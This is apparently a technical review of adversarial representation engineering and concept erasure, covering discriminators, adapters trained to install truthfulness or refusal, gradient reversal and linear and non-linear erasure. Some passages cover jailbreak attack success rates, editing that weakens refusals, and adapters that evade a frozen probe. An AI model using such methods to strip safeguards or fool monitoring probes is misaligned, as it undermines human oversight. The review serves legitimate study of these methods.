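### Discriminators that are too simple or too good

The derivation needs a discriminator that can represent any function. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) obtains the Jensen–Shannon divergence by taking the best value over all possible discriminators. A restricted family gives only a lower bound on the divergence, so the groups may still be very different when a small discriminator fails to tell them apart.

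For example, suppose that one coordinate h of the activation is −2 or +2, equally often, when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. A linear probe on h has an AUROC of 0.5, because half the positive examples lie on each side of the negative ones. Its best cross-entropy fit has w = 0, which gives the adapter no gradient. Yet two ReLU units can compute |h| − 1, which separates the two groups perfectly. More generally, the best cross-entropy fit of a linear probe on balanced data has w = 0 whenever the two groups have the same mean, even if they differ in other ways.

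A very good discriminator causes a different problem, because it may give the adapter no gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that if the two distributions occupy separate regions, some perfect discriminator is completely flat on both. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then log 2 however close the regions are, so it provides no gradient for moving them closer together. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) notes that GANs are typically near this situation early in training, when real and generated samples barely overlap.

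Arjovsky and Bottou also measured the effect in an image GAN. They stopped training the generator after 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data and trained a new discriminator against it. Within 4,000 discriminator steps, the gradient of the original loss fell by as much as five orders of magnitude. The gradient of the non-saturating loss grew and became noisier, and its updates made the images worse.

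Activations are easy to separate almost perfectly. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 200 examples under any labelling, even a random one, barring coincidences such as duplicate points. A linear score helps here because its slope is w everywhere, so it cannot flatten around the data. With a hinge loss, it still pushes at full strength on every activation short of the margin. This probably helps explain why the September 2026 study could refit its linear probe so thoroughly between adapter steps without losing the training signal.

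### Why good detection can give a poor training signal

AUROC depends on the discriminator's scores for the activations in a test set. The adapter's gradient depends on how those scores change as the activations move, and the test set may contain no examples at the new positions. Arjovsky and Bottou describe the extreme case, a flat discriminator with an AUROC of 1 and a gradient of zero.

More often, the gradient exists but its direction is unreliable. With few examples and thousands of dimensions, many vectors w separate the training data equally well. Gao and colleagues measured this by repeatedly dropping a random 20% of the examples and refitting. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the median cosine similarity between refitted directions was 0.90 for their tuned probe and 0.81 (an angle of about 36 degrees) for one with a fixed penalty. The difference between class means was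 more stable than the tuned probe on average, but about 7 percentage points less accurate in the wider accuracy comparison. Neither stability nor accuracy shows which direction would change the model's behaviour.

Steering experiments provide some direct evidence. Chen and colleagues compared their polytope with an ordinary neural network of the same size. The network classified better on all three models tested (97.3% against 91.2% on Llama 2 7B), but steering with the polytope defended better against harmful requests. The two discriminators also had different training losses, so the shape of the boundary may not be the whole explanation. In adapter training, too, the September 2026 study's linear probe and non-linear polytope detected harmfulness about equally well at the start but reduced it by different amounts.

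The linear probe has the same slope for harmful and harmless activations, so the adapter can lower the loss by shifting all of them along −w. A uniform shift can bring the hinge loss to zero without changing the AUROC, and it leaves the difference between harmful and harmless text available to later layers. The September 2026 study observed this kind of shift with a frozen probe. Refitting the probe moves its boundary along with the activations, so a uniform shift lowers the loss only until the boundary has moved as far as the activations.

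## Training an adapter to make a concept present

The main idea of Adversarial Representation Engineering (ARE) is to refit the discriminator as the activations move. *Towards General Conceptual Model Editing via Adversarial Representation Engineering* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) gives the algorithm and applies it to truthfulness and refusal. The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because it used models from 2023 and left out several comparisons that later researchers have made.

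### The algorithm

The inputs are a language model G, a discriminator D, n target prompts, n anti-target prompts, the layers to edit, the layers to read, and the number of epochs T. G(x) denotes the activations that prompt x produces at the chosen layers, joined into one vector, not the text of the model's reply. D(G(x)) is the discriminator's estimated probability that x is a target prompt. Zhang and colleagues treat the two networks as a single model, M(x) = D(G(x)), so one backward pass computes gradients from the discriminator's output back to the adapter.

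They first add LoRA weights θ to the layers they want to edit. Each epoch then has three steps:

1. Run all 2n prompts through the adapted model and store the activations in two labelled groups, R_T for the target prompts and R_A for the anti-target prompts.
2. Update the discriminator's weights δ to lower its classification loss:
   L(δ) = −(1/2n) [Σ log D(r) over R_T + Σ log(1 − D(r)) over R_A].
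3. Hold δ fixed and update θ to lower the adapter's loss, which covers every prompt in both sets:
   L(θ) = −(1/2n) Σ log D(G(x)).

After the last epoch, the experimenter discards D and keeps the adapted model.

Step 3 includes the target prompts even though they already elicit the concept. This loss pushes hardest on activations that the discriminator places in the wrong class, so the adapter mostly moves the anti-target activations. The weak push on the target activations helps keep the adapter from moving them into the wrong class.

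Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a plot of activations for 256 prompts, half from each of two classes. The classes start as separate clusters. After 30 epochs, the class that the discriminator already accepted has stayed in place, and the other has nearly merged with it. They made the plot with t-SNE, which distorts distances when it compresses long vectors into two dimensions, so the plot is weak evidence about how well a classifier could still separate the classes.

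During this training, the model processes each prompt without generating a reply, and the loss depends only on its activations at the end of the prompt. Training therefore takes little compute, but the loss doesn't measure whether the model's replies have changed. The method relies on those activations determining what the model writes next. *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adversarial scheme with a very different discriminator, in which a single language model acts as both generator and discriminator and training updates the two roles in turn.

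Training can stop before epoch T if the discriminator can no longer tell the two groups apart and its loss levels off near log 2. This loss should be measured in step 2, after the discriminator has been refitted. The adapter's loss in step 3 can fall just because the activations have crossed the current boundary, which a refitted discriminator may then redraw. Zhang and colleagues don't give a stopping threshold or the number of discriminator updates per epoch. Without that number, a high discriminator loss is ambiguous, since the groups may have merged or the discriminator may have had too few updates to separate them.

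### The settings

The discriminator was the two-layer network with 512 hidden units, applied to activations at the last token of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained with Adam at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ on fewer than 1,000 examples. For refusal, training took 50 epochs (about 30 minutes) on Llama-2 7B Chat, but only 3 epochs (about 3 minutes) on Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B. The researchers attribute the difference to the weaker safety training of Vicuna and Guanaco. For truthfulness, they changed only the dataset.

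The paper is inconsistent about which layers the discriminator read. The appendix gives the last five layers, but the main text gives layers −18 to −23, counting back from the end, which would be about layers 10 to 15 in a 32-layer model. The middle layers would be more conventional. Bartoszcze and colleagues found that single-layer methods always intervene on a middle layer, usually layer 15 or 16 in models of this size.

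Anyone who wants to repeat the work needs to know which layers the discriminator read, because ARE has no loss that could train adapter weights after the last of them. If the discriminator read layers 10 to 15, more than half of the network's layers stayed unchanged, but if it read the last five, training could have changed almost every layer. The paper also omits the rank of the LoRA matrices and the list of layers that received them.

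### Truthfulness in both directions

The truthfulness experiment used the 500 Alpaca instructions, with a request for a truthful answer added to half of them. Zhang and colleagues call this request a prefix, but their template places it after the instruction. If the template is right, the discriminator read the model's state just after the request, where traces of the request are likely to be strongest.

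Zhang and colleagues tested the result on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has about five options per question and one correct answer. They shuffled the options, labelled them with letters and asked the model to choose. Most evaluations instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to the options, so these scores are not comparable with most published ones. Random choice would score 22.60%.

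On TruthfulQA, Llama-2 7B improved from 30.35% to 52.14%. Mistral 7B started at 40.51% and gained more than 11 percentage points. Sampling error cannot explain these gains, because the standard error for the benchmark's 817 questions is below 2 points. None of the training prompts came from TruthfulQA, so the adapter had to apply what it learned from ordinary instructions.

Skipping difficult questions doesn't explain the gain either. A model could raise its score that way, because the stated metric divides right answers by answers given, but every score reported for Llama-2 matches a whole number of correct answers out of 817. The unedited model had 248 and the edited one had 426.

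The size of the improvement is surprising because the adapter was trained to reproduce the model's own state after a request for a truthful answer. When Zhang and colleagues added that request to the test questions, Llama-2 scored 34.27%. An adapter that perfectly reproduced the request's effect should have led to about the same score, but Llama-2 with the trained adapter scored almost 18 points higher.

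One possible explanation is that the adapter overshot its target. Late in training, when the discriminator gives both groups a probability near 0.5, training pushes the target prompts as strongly as the anti-target prompts. Both groups can then move past where the target activations started. Training may also have made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions in general. A second multiple-choice test on a topic unrelated to misconceptions would help distinguish these explanations.

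Zhang and colleagues also trained adapters in the opposite direction, with target prompts that asked for an untruthful answer. Llama-2's score fell to 11.75%, or 96 correct answers, compared with 22.60%, or about 185, for random guessing. A model that was confused or always chose the first option should have scored close to chance. To score so far below chance, the model needs some information about which option is correct, which it uses to avoid that option.

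That information could be about which claims are popular rather than which are true. The wrong options in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, so a model that leaned more heavily towards popular claims would also score below chance. Unanswered questions could also have lowered the score, if the researchers counted them as wrong. A model that guessed at random would score 11.75% if it failed to answer 48% of the questions. The paper doesn't report the number of valid answers, which would show whether this happened.

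Mistral's result in this direction is harder to interpret. Its score fell to 22.03%, almost exactly chance, which could mean partial success at avoiding the truth or a general loss of ability. Asking Mistral for untruthful answers barely changed its score (40.26%, compared with 40.51% without the request), so the adapter had an effect that the instruction alone did not.

A superficial feature of the options could explain the changes in both directions. Suppose the true options tend to be worded more cautiously than the false ones. An adapter that made the model prefer cautious wording would then raise the score, and one that made it prefer bold claims would push the score below chance. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises a similar concern about methods that edit single facts in a model. It argues that these methods, like adversarial attacks, look for the easiest change that produces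 a desired output, which encourages shortcuts over changes in meaning. ARE edits concepts, not facts, so this is only an analogy. Experimenters could test whether wording explains the changes by rewriting the options so that true and false ones are equally cautious.

### Was a single vector the problem?

The adapter also beat inference-time intervention, the steering method that scored 36.84% on Llama-2. Zhang and colleagues had argued that one vector cannot capture a concept well, and later work on nearly the same model supports this. *TruthFlow* (2025) attached a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, averaged the activations of Llama-2 7B Chat over the tokens, and drew an arrow from the incorrect answer's average to the correct one's in a two-dimensional projection. The arrows differed so much between questions that the paper concluded no single correction would work for every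 question, so its method computes one for each query.

This is a good reason to let the change depend on the input, but any adapter can do that without an adversary.

### Stronger refusals

For refusals, Zhang and colleagues trained on prompts labelled normal or malicious and measured how often the edited models refused malicious requests. They tested plain requests and requests modified by two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. The table gives refusal rates in percent. "Best prompt defence" is the better result in each column from two methods that add a reminder or examples to the prompt.

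| Model | Plain request | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat, unedited | 100.0 | 70.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat, best prompt defence | 100.0 | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama-2 7B Chat, ARE | 100.0 | 99.0 | 89.7 |
| Vicuna 7B, unedited | 95.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Vicuna 7B, best prompt defence | 99.7 | 12.3 | 18.4 |
| Vicuna 7B, ARE | 100.0 | 44.3 | 32.3 |

The adapter gave the highest refusal rate under both attacks on both models. On Vicuna, the refusal rate rose by 41.1 percentage points under AutoDAN (from 3.2% to 44.3%) and by 28.8 points under GCG (from 3.5% to 32.3%). The text overstates this result by reporting 41.1% and 28.8% as the attack success rates after training. Vicuna still failed to refuse 55.7% of the AutoDAN requests and 67.7% of the GCG requests, and these are the success rates if every reply that isn't a refusal counts as a success for the attacker.

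A more serious problem is that there are no results for harmless requests. Step 3 of the algorithm pushes every prompt towards the target class. If the concept to install is refusal, the target set is the malicious prompts, because they elicit refusals. The adapter's loss then falls as normal prompts resemble malicious ones more closely. Taken literally, the algorithm would train the model to refuse ordinary questions.

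Zhang and colleagues wanted to preserve the model's usefulness on normal prompts, but they don't describe a loss term for this or report how often the model refused those prompts. A model that refused everything would score 100% in every column of the table. The results therefore show that the adapter made refusal more common, but not that it made the model better at deciding when to refuse.

An appendix table is meant to extend the refusal experiments to larger models, including one with 70 billion weights. All six of its numbers also appear in the main results, where they are listed for smaller models and three of them are listed under a different baseline method. At least one table must contain a copying error, so the appendix provides no evidence about how the method scales.

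### Text quality and general ability

Training against a single objective can make a model repetitive, because a few stock phrases may satisfy the objective every time. Zhang and colleagues expected less repetition from ARE because its discriminator, and therefore its objective, keeps changing. They measured the shares of four-word sequences and of whole sentences that repeat earlier ones, each calculated as 1 − (distinct ÷ all). They also used Self-BLEU, which measures how much different parts of the text overlap. Lower values on all three measures mean more varied text.

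The same loop can also weaken a model's refusals, and the scores below come from Llama-2 7B models edited in that direction.

| Source of text | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 1.10% | 0.00% | 0.008 |
| Unedited model | 4.01% | 0.04% | 0.035 |
| ARE | 7.53% | 0.07% | 0.078 |
| Contrast-vector steering | 22.92% | 6.88% | 0.503 |

Two other fine-tuning methods repeated 15.78% and 23.60% of four-word sequences, so ARE increased repetition the least of the edits tested. But it still nearly doubled the unedited model's rate and more than doubled its Self-BLEU score. The comparison also doesn't isolate the cause that Zhang and colleagues propose, because the methods differ in their data, losses and trainable weights, and none of them is ARE with a fixed discriminator.

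Varied text can still be wrong, and the paper has no test of general knowledge or reasoning to support its claim that editing leaves baseline performance intact. Later results in *LinEAS* (2025) show why such a test is needed. *LinEAS* learns steering from a distributional loss, which compares whole sets of activations and so offers an alternative to a trained discriminator. The method is evaluated on both TruthfulQA and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. With only 32 training samples, an earlier steering method called Lin-AcT made two Qwen models less truthful than they were without steering. On Gemma2-2B it failed completely on MMLU, which an evaluation limited to TruthfulQA would have missed.

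*Steer2Edit* (2026), which converts steering vectors into edits of a model's components, also treats truthfulness and ability as a trade-off. It measured how often Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B assigned a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one, and tested the same models on mathematics, programming and common sense. At similar levels of general ability, its edits produced more truthful models than three other methods. For ARE, a plot of TruthfulQA and MMLU scores over the course of training would provide the corresponding evidence, and would also show whether 50 epochs was too many.

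### Comparisons that would isolate the adversary's effect

The results do not show whether the alternating training caused the gains. The survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues repeats the original figures without rerunning the method, so it adds no independent evidence. Three further experiments would help identify the cause of the gains.

The first comparison is to fit the discriminator once, on the original model, and then train the adapter against it for the same number of updates. If this also raised Llama-2's TruthfulQA score to about 52%, refitting would be unnecessary. If the adapter's loss fell but the score stayed near 30%, that would be evidence that the adapter was evading the discriminator, and a strong argument for refitting. Zhang and colleagues justify their whole design by arguing that a discriminator fitted only once is unreliable, but they don't report this run. *Alignment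 via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which doesn't cite ARE, later made the comparison and found that refitting was essential. That supports the general idea, although its probes scored text the model had written, whereas ARE's discriminator scored only prompts.

To test the stopping rule, the experimenter would fit a new classifier on the adapted model's activations after training and evaluate it on unused prompts from both sets. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that this kind of classifier can no longer separate the two sets. A high AUROC would mean that the original discriminator had stopped detecting a difference that was still there.

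Even a high AUROC would need careful interpretation, because a fresh probe might detect only the sentence added to the target prompts while the model now treats every prompt as a request for the truth. A low AUROC would not be enough to show that the concept is present, so the experimenter would still have to examine the model's answers.

A third run would use the same procedure but assign the target and anti-target labels at random. Any improvement in that run would come from something other than the concept, such as the general effects of fine-tuning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) includes a comparable control for a simpler method, which fine-tunes a model towards a fixed vector. With a vector for truthfulness, Mistral 7B gained an average of 6.6 points on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice tasks and 12.7 on its open-ended ones, compared with 0.4 and 0.8 with a random vector.

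The contents of the vector therefore mattered a great deal, and fine-tuning alone did little. This makes it more plausible that ARE's gains also depended on its labels. It also shows that a fixed target can improve truthfulness without an adversary. The multiple-choice gain is smaller than ARE's, but the two methods used different data, and their results can't be compared directly because ARE scored TruthfulQA in an unusual way.

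## Training an adapter to make a concept unreadable

Concept erasure aims for activations that do not reveal a concept, such as the writer's gender. A network could meet this aim by producing the same activation for every input, but that would also remove all other information, so erasure usually adds a loss for a task that the network must still perform.

### Gradient reversal

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced gradient reversal to make a classifier trained on labelled images from one source, such as computer-generated house numbers, also work on unlabelled photographs. The method trains the features so that a second classifier cannot tell from them which source an image came from. If the second classifier predicts gender instead of the source, the same method erases gender from the features.

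For an adapter with weights θ, a task classifier with weights ψ and a discriminator with weights δ, the joint objective is

choose θ and ψ to minimise L_task(θ, ψ) − λ·L_disc(θ, δ)

choose δ to minimise L_disc(θ, δ)

where λ sets the importance of erasure relative to the task. The minus sign means that the adapter and the discriminator pull L_disc in opposite directions.

Ganin and Lempitsky put a layer R with no trainable weights between the activations and the discriminator. In the forward pass it changes nothing, so R(h) = h. In the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ, as if its derivative were −λI, where I is the identity matrix. The discriminator therefore learns normally from the true activations, while the adapter receives

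∂L_task/∂θ − λ·∂L_disc/∂θ

A single backward pass updates all three sets of weights, so the discriminator gets only one step for each step of the adapter.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer treatment of the method, applies λ to the discriminator's loss instead of in the gradient reversal layer, which just multiplies the gradient by −1. The adapter's gradient is the same, but with plain gradient descent a small λ also slows the discriminator's learning.

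An untrained discriminator gives a noisy signal, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised λ gradually according to λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. Their classifier, trained on labelled handwritten digits, reached 81.5% accuracy on digits over photographic backgrounds, compared with 57.5% without the discriminator. The method failed when they trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers.

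Too large a λ can erase the task along with the concept. Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, used λ = 100 to make predictions independent of protected attributes such as age and gender. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, their model had an accuracy of 75.43%. The gap between the two groups' average predictions was 0.0000, and the agreement between each person's prediction and those for similar people was 1.0000. A model that predicted the majority class for everyone would get the same two fairness scores and an accuracy of about 75%, because about three quarters of the people in Adult belong to that class. Raff and Sylvester report that any λ from 50 to 2,000 works equally well, as one would expect if the model had stopped using its input.

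### Recovering a concept after erasure

Elazar and Goldberg found that a high discriminator error, which Ganin and Lempitsky took as one sign of success, can be badly misleading. They trained a recurrent network to predict the sentiment of tweets while a discriminator with one hidden layer tried to predict the writer's race from the network's final state. After 50 epochs the discriminator was right 49.0% of the time, where chance was 50%. They then froze the network and trained a new probe, with the same architecture as the discriminator, on the same data. The probe was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

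A fresh probe reached 64.5% without any erasure, so adversarial training had removed more than half of the probe's advantage over chance. Judging by the discriminator's score, one would have concluded that it had removed all of that advantage. For gender, the fresh probe's accuracy fell only from 60.1% to 58.5%, even though the discriminator was again close to chance.

The fresh probe was no more powerful than the discriminator, but its task was easier because its inputs didn't change while it trained. The discriminator's accuracy describes one setting of its weights at one moment, whereas a concept is unreadable only if every setting fails. Suppose the network stores race in a single coordinate and flips its sign every few steps. A discriminator that needs a few steps to adjust will be right about half the time on average, but a probe fitted to any snapshot of the network will be right every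 time. Real training is messier, but the same lag can hide information. A discriminator at chance also provides a poor training signal, because its gradient may not point along the directions that still carry the concept.

Elazar and Goldberg tested some other explanations. If the network had removed information about race only from the tweets it was trained on, probes fitted and tested within the training data should have scored about 50%. They scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, which rules out overfitting as the main cause. Tweets whose writers' race the probes consistently identified contained rarer words, so the network may have had too few chances to adjust their vectors. This can only be part of the explanation, because when Elazar and Goldberg combined components from two networks, one with strong erasure and one with none, the recurrent layer affected recovery more than the word vectors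 did.

Strengthening the discriminator helped only in some cases. Using five discriminators with different random starting weights lowered the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten, the network could not learn the task at all. Larger discriminators helped for gender but not for race. Periodically resetting the discriminator to random weights did not improve results further.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) point out in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that a fresh probe's accuracy is only a lower bound on what the best possible classifier could recover. When they varied the size of their probe and its training data, its accuracy in recovering gender from an image model's outputs stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%. That stability is reassuring, but another kind of classifier might still do better.

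### Reversed encodings

A discriminator can also do worse than chance, which may look like especially thorough erasure. Suppose that the attribute a is +1 or −1 equally often, the activation h equals a, and the discriminator's score for the positive class is z = 3h. Its cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−3)), or 0.049. The adapter could now do either of two things:

- Set h to 0 for everyone. The attribute is gone, and the loss is log 2, or 0.693.
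- Replace h with −h. The discriminator is wrong every time, and the loss is log(1 + e³), or 3.049.

Gradient reversal trains the adapter to increase the discriminator's loss. While the discriminator stays fixed, the adapter raises that loss more by reversing the attribute than by erasing it, and anyone who flips the discriminator's answers then recovers the attribute perfectly.

Refitting the discriminator removes the reward, because the discriminator learns z = −3h and its loss returns to 0.049. On balanced data, a fully fitted discriminator never has a training loss above log 2 (about 0.693), because predicting 50% for every example would achieve that loss. A loss that stays well above 0.693 therefore means that the discriminator is not keeping up with the adapter's changes.

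Raff and Sylvester describe a version of this problem that explains where the gradient has to be reversed. If the experimenter trained the whole network, including the branch that predicts the attribute, to predict the attribute incorrectly, the network could compute it accurately and invert it at the end, leaving the accurate version available to the task classifier. Gradient reversal trains the attribute branch to predict the attribute correctly and flips the gradient only where it enters the shared layers.

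In practice, probes can also score below chance. At one setting of λ, Elazar and Goldberg's fresh probe for gender was right only 42.8% of the time, which is as informative as 57.2% because its answers can be flipped.

### Debiasing adapters

Most early work on adversarial erasure changed all the network's weights, which made the erasure permanent even for uses that didn't need it. For example, a search engine might need to ignore gender for a query about becoming a chief executive but not for one about early symptoms of pregnancy. Kumar and colleagues therefore put the erasure into adapters that a user can switch off. The adapters are small networks with one hidden layer, placed inside the transformer blocks of the language model BERT, whose own weights stay frozen.

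Training has three stages:

1. Train a task adapter on the task loss alone.
2. For each protected attribute, train a separate debiasing adapter with reversed gradients from a discriminator for that attribute. The task loss plays no part here.
3. Freeze all the adapters and train a fusion layer on the task loss and the reversed discriminator losses together.

The fusion layer uses attention to compute a weight for each adapter from the current activation. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the adapters' outputs. Using only the task adapter restores the version without erasure.

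Gender usually stays readable when a vector that reveals it is mixed with one that doesn't, so it isn't obvious why a weighted sum of the adapters' outputs should erase it. The debiasing adapter's output could carry gender with the opposite sign and so cancel the gender component of the task adapter's output. It could also mask that component with other variation, or the fusion layer could give the task adapter very little weight.

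Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three datasets: the 430,000 biographies, with 28 occupations to predict; about 62,000 tweets labelled for hate speech, with the writer's race inferred from dialect; and about 200,000 tweets, with the task of predicting whether the writer mentioned another user. Each cell in the table gives the task accuracy, then the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) of a fresh probe for the attribute, both in percent. They trained five probes per model and reported the best.

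| Task and attribute | Chance for probe | Task adapter only | One adapter for task and erasure | Separate adapters with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, gender | 50 | 84.8 / 67.8 | 84.4 / 60.9 | 84.9 / 58.9 |
| Hate speech, dialect | 50 | 82.3 / 95.9 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 84.8 / 73.5 |
| Mentions, gender | 50 | 92.3 / 70.0 | 89.9 / 52.9 | 92.4 / 51.6 |
| Mentions, age (five groups) | 20 | 92.3 / 42.9 | 89.9 / 21.8 | 92.4 / 22.0 |

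Erasure barely reduced task accuracy, and in the mentions task it brought recovery of both attributes close to chance. Dialect remained easy to recover. The advantage of separate adapters over a single one is less certain. The fused model had 24.8 million trainable weights and the single adapter had 4.4 million, so the extra capacity could account for some of the improvement.

### Removable subnetworks

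In *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*, Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues (2022) store the erasure as changes to a few of the network's existing weights. For each attribute, they learn a set of differences, almost all zero, and add these to the original weights. Subtracting them restores the original network exactly. Unlike the adapters of Kumar and colleagues, this method adds no layers to run.

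Each difference is the product of a value and a mask that can switch it off. The training loss combines the task loss, the reversed discriminator loss and a penalty on the number of differences left switched on. Hauzenberger and colleagues then keep only the largest differences, up to 1% of BERT's weights. For gender in the mentions task, 0.01% of the weights, or about 11,000, was enough, while for age they used the full 1%.

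The subnetworks were trained in two ways. In the parallel version, each batch of data updates the main network on the task and then updates the subnetwork. In the later version, the main network is trained and frozen before the subnetwork is added, so this method could add erasure to an existing model. On the biographies, a newly trained probe recovered gender with 67.2% balanced accuracy from the ordinary network, 61.6% with a subnetwork added later and 53.7% with one trained in parallel. Occupation accuracy stayed at about 84% throughout. Adversarial training of all the weights gave 56.9%, so the parallel subnetwork hid gender better than changing the whole network did. For dialect the order was reversed, with 66.0% for the later version and 75.4% for the parallel one, but those results varied a lot between runs.

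An attractive feature of this design is that users could combine subnetworks trained separately. In the parallel version, the evidence for this is weak. Adding both the gender and age subnetworks gave 52.8% for gender and 30.2% for age, but the age subnetwork alone had already given 53.8% and 30.1%. The later version provides a better test, because there each subnetwork worked mainly on its own attribute:

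| Subnetworks added to the frozen model | Mentions accuracy | Gender recovered | Age recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 70.4 | 53.6 |
| Gender | 93.7 | 57.0 | 45.4 |
| Age | 93.7 | 63.7 | 31.7 |
| Both | 92.3 | 57.7 | 32.0 |

The combined model kept nearly the full effect of each subnetwork but lost about 1.4 points of task accuracy. This result comes from one dataset with two attributes, so it is weak evidence about what would happen with five or ten.

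### Closed-form linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023) guarantees that any linear classifier will fail to read the concept, which none of these adversarial methods does. It uses no discriminator or gradient descent. It relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation.

If all the class means are equal, a linear classifier trained with a convex loss can do no better than a constant classifier, which gives every example the same score. This is because the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality), and a linear classifier's average score for a class is its score at the class mean. Conversely, if the means differ, adding a small weight to a constant classifier in the direction of the difference lowers its cross-entropy.

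To equalise the means of two classes, let d be the difference between them, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. When Σ is invertible, the *LEACE* formula reduces to

r(h) = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

This removes one dimension. Of all affine maps (matrix multiplication plus a constant) that equalise the means, it changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

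For example, take two coordinates with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and suppose the class means differ only in the first, so d = (1, 0). The formula leaves the second coordinate unchanged and replaces the first with μ₁ + 0.5(h₂ − μ₂), its best linear prediction from the second. Setting the first coordinate to a constant would also equalise the means, but it would discard the part of that coordinate that can be predicted from the second.

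The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. When the class means are already equal, the formula changes nothing, even if a small non-linear network can predict the concept perfectly. The later layers of a language model are also non-linear, so they may still be able to use the concept. *LEACE* also describes concept scrubbing, which applies the formula to each layer in turn, but the guarantee at each layer still covers only linear classifiers.

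The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute d, μ and Σ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fully fitted linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on those data by construction, so this score is not evidence about new examples.

### Erasure against non-linear classifiers

To defeat every classifier, an eraser has to make the whole distribution of activations the same for each group, not just the mean. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, do this by density matching. They learn a projection that keeps r dimensions and discards the rest, and they choose those dimensions to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the groups:

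MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are projected activations from one group, b and b′ are from the other, and k measures similarity, from 1 for identical vectors towards 0 for distant ones. The result is positive if members of a group resemble each other more than they resemble the other group. With the Gaussian similarity used here, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

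This loss needs no discriminator, so it avoids the problem of a discriminator falling behind the adapter. But training only reduces an estimate of the discrepancy from a finite sample, so it isn't guaranteed to bring the discrepancy to zero. Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying *LEACE* first, because density matching alone had trouble removing strong differences in the means. Hauzenberger and colleagues also tried this kind of loss in their subnetworks, where it worked less well than a discriminator. On the biographies, it left gender recoverable at 58.8%, compared with 53.7% for the discriminator.

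*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The encoder turns an activation X into an erased version Z. The decoder is trained to reconstruct X from Z and the true concept label C. Because the decoder is given C, it can reconstruct X without Z containing the concept. A second loss term penalises statistical dependence between Z and C.

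Their main theorem assumes that each activation is determined by C and by some other content U, that different combinations always give different activations, and that U is independent of C. If reconstruction is perfect and Z is independent of C, then Z retains all of U. The argument uses entropy H, the amount of information in a variable, and treats the activations as discrete:

- Z is computed from X, so the information they share is H(Z).
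- Z is independent of C, so H(Z) = H(Z|C), the entropy that remains once C is known.
- Given C, perfect reconstruction means that X and Z determine each other, so H(Z|C) = H(X|C) = H(U).

No representation that is independent of C can hold more information about X than this. Independence also means that no classifier, linear or not, can use the representation to predict C. The theorem describes an ideal result, but Simai and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee training will reach that result.

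Both papers tested their methods on gender in biographies, using frozen BERT activations:

| Method | Gender recovered | Occupation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| *LEACE*, then density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| *LEACE*, then density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Guessing gender without the activations is correct 53.5% of the time. Among methods that erased gender to a similar degree, the autoencoder lost the least information about occupation, though the two papers used separately trained probes, so small differences mean little. The debiasing adapters kept nearly all their task accuracy, but this was easier than removing gender from general-purpose activations because they started from a network trained to predict occupation, in which gender could be recovered with only 67.8% accuracy.

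Saillenfest and Lemberger also calculated how many bits a probe needs to encode the gender labels, where a higher number means that gender is harder to extract. Density matching scored about 193 kilobits, lower than two earlier non-linear methods, which scored 212 and 237. However, those methods kept less information about occupation, with accuracies of 51.4% and 55.6%.

An autoencoder is also awkward to use inside a working language model, because Z is not in the format that the later layers take as input. Decoding Z with the same concept label for every input would produce vectors in the original format, which could not reveal more about the true concept than Z does, but any reconstruction error would pass to the later layers. An adapter avoids this problem because the task loss trains the network to work with the adapter's altered activations.

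### When the concept and the task go together

With all these methods, erasing a concept conflicts with performing the task when the two are associated. Elazar and Goldberg's unbalanced dataset, for example, has equal numbers of positive and negative tweets, but men wrote 80% of the positive ones and women 80% of the negative ones. Suppose the mean activation is m₁ for positive tweets and m₀ for negative ones, regardless of the writer's gender. The mean is then 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀ for men and 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀ for women, a difference of 0.6(m₁ − m₀). Erasing gender requires this difference to be zero, so m₁ must equal m₀, which leaves a linear classifier with no information about sentiment.

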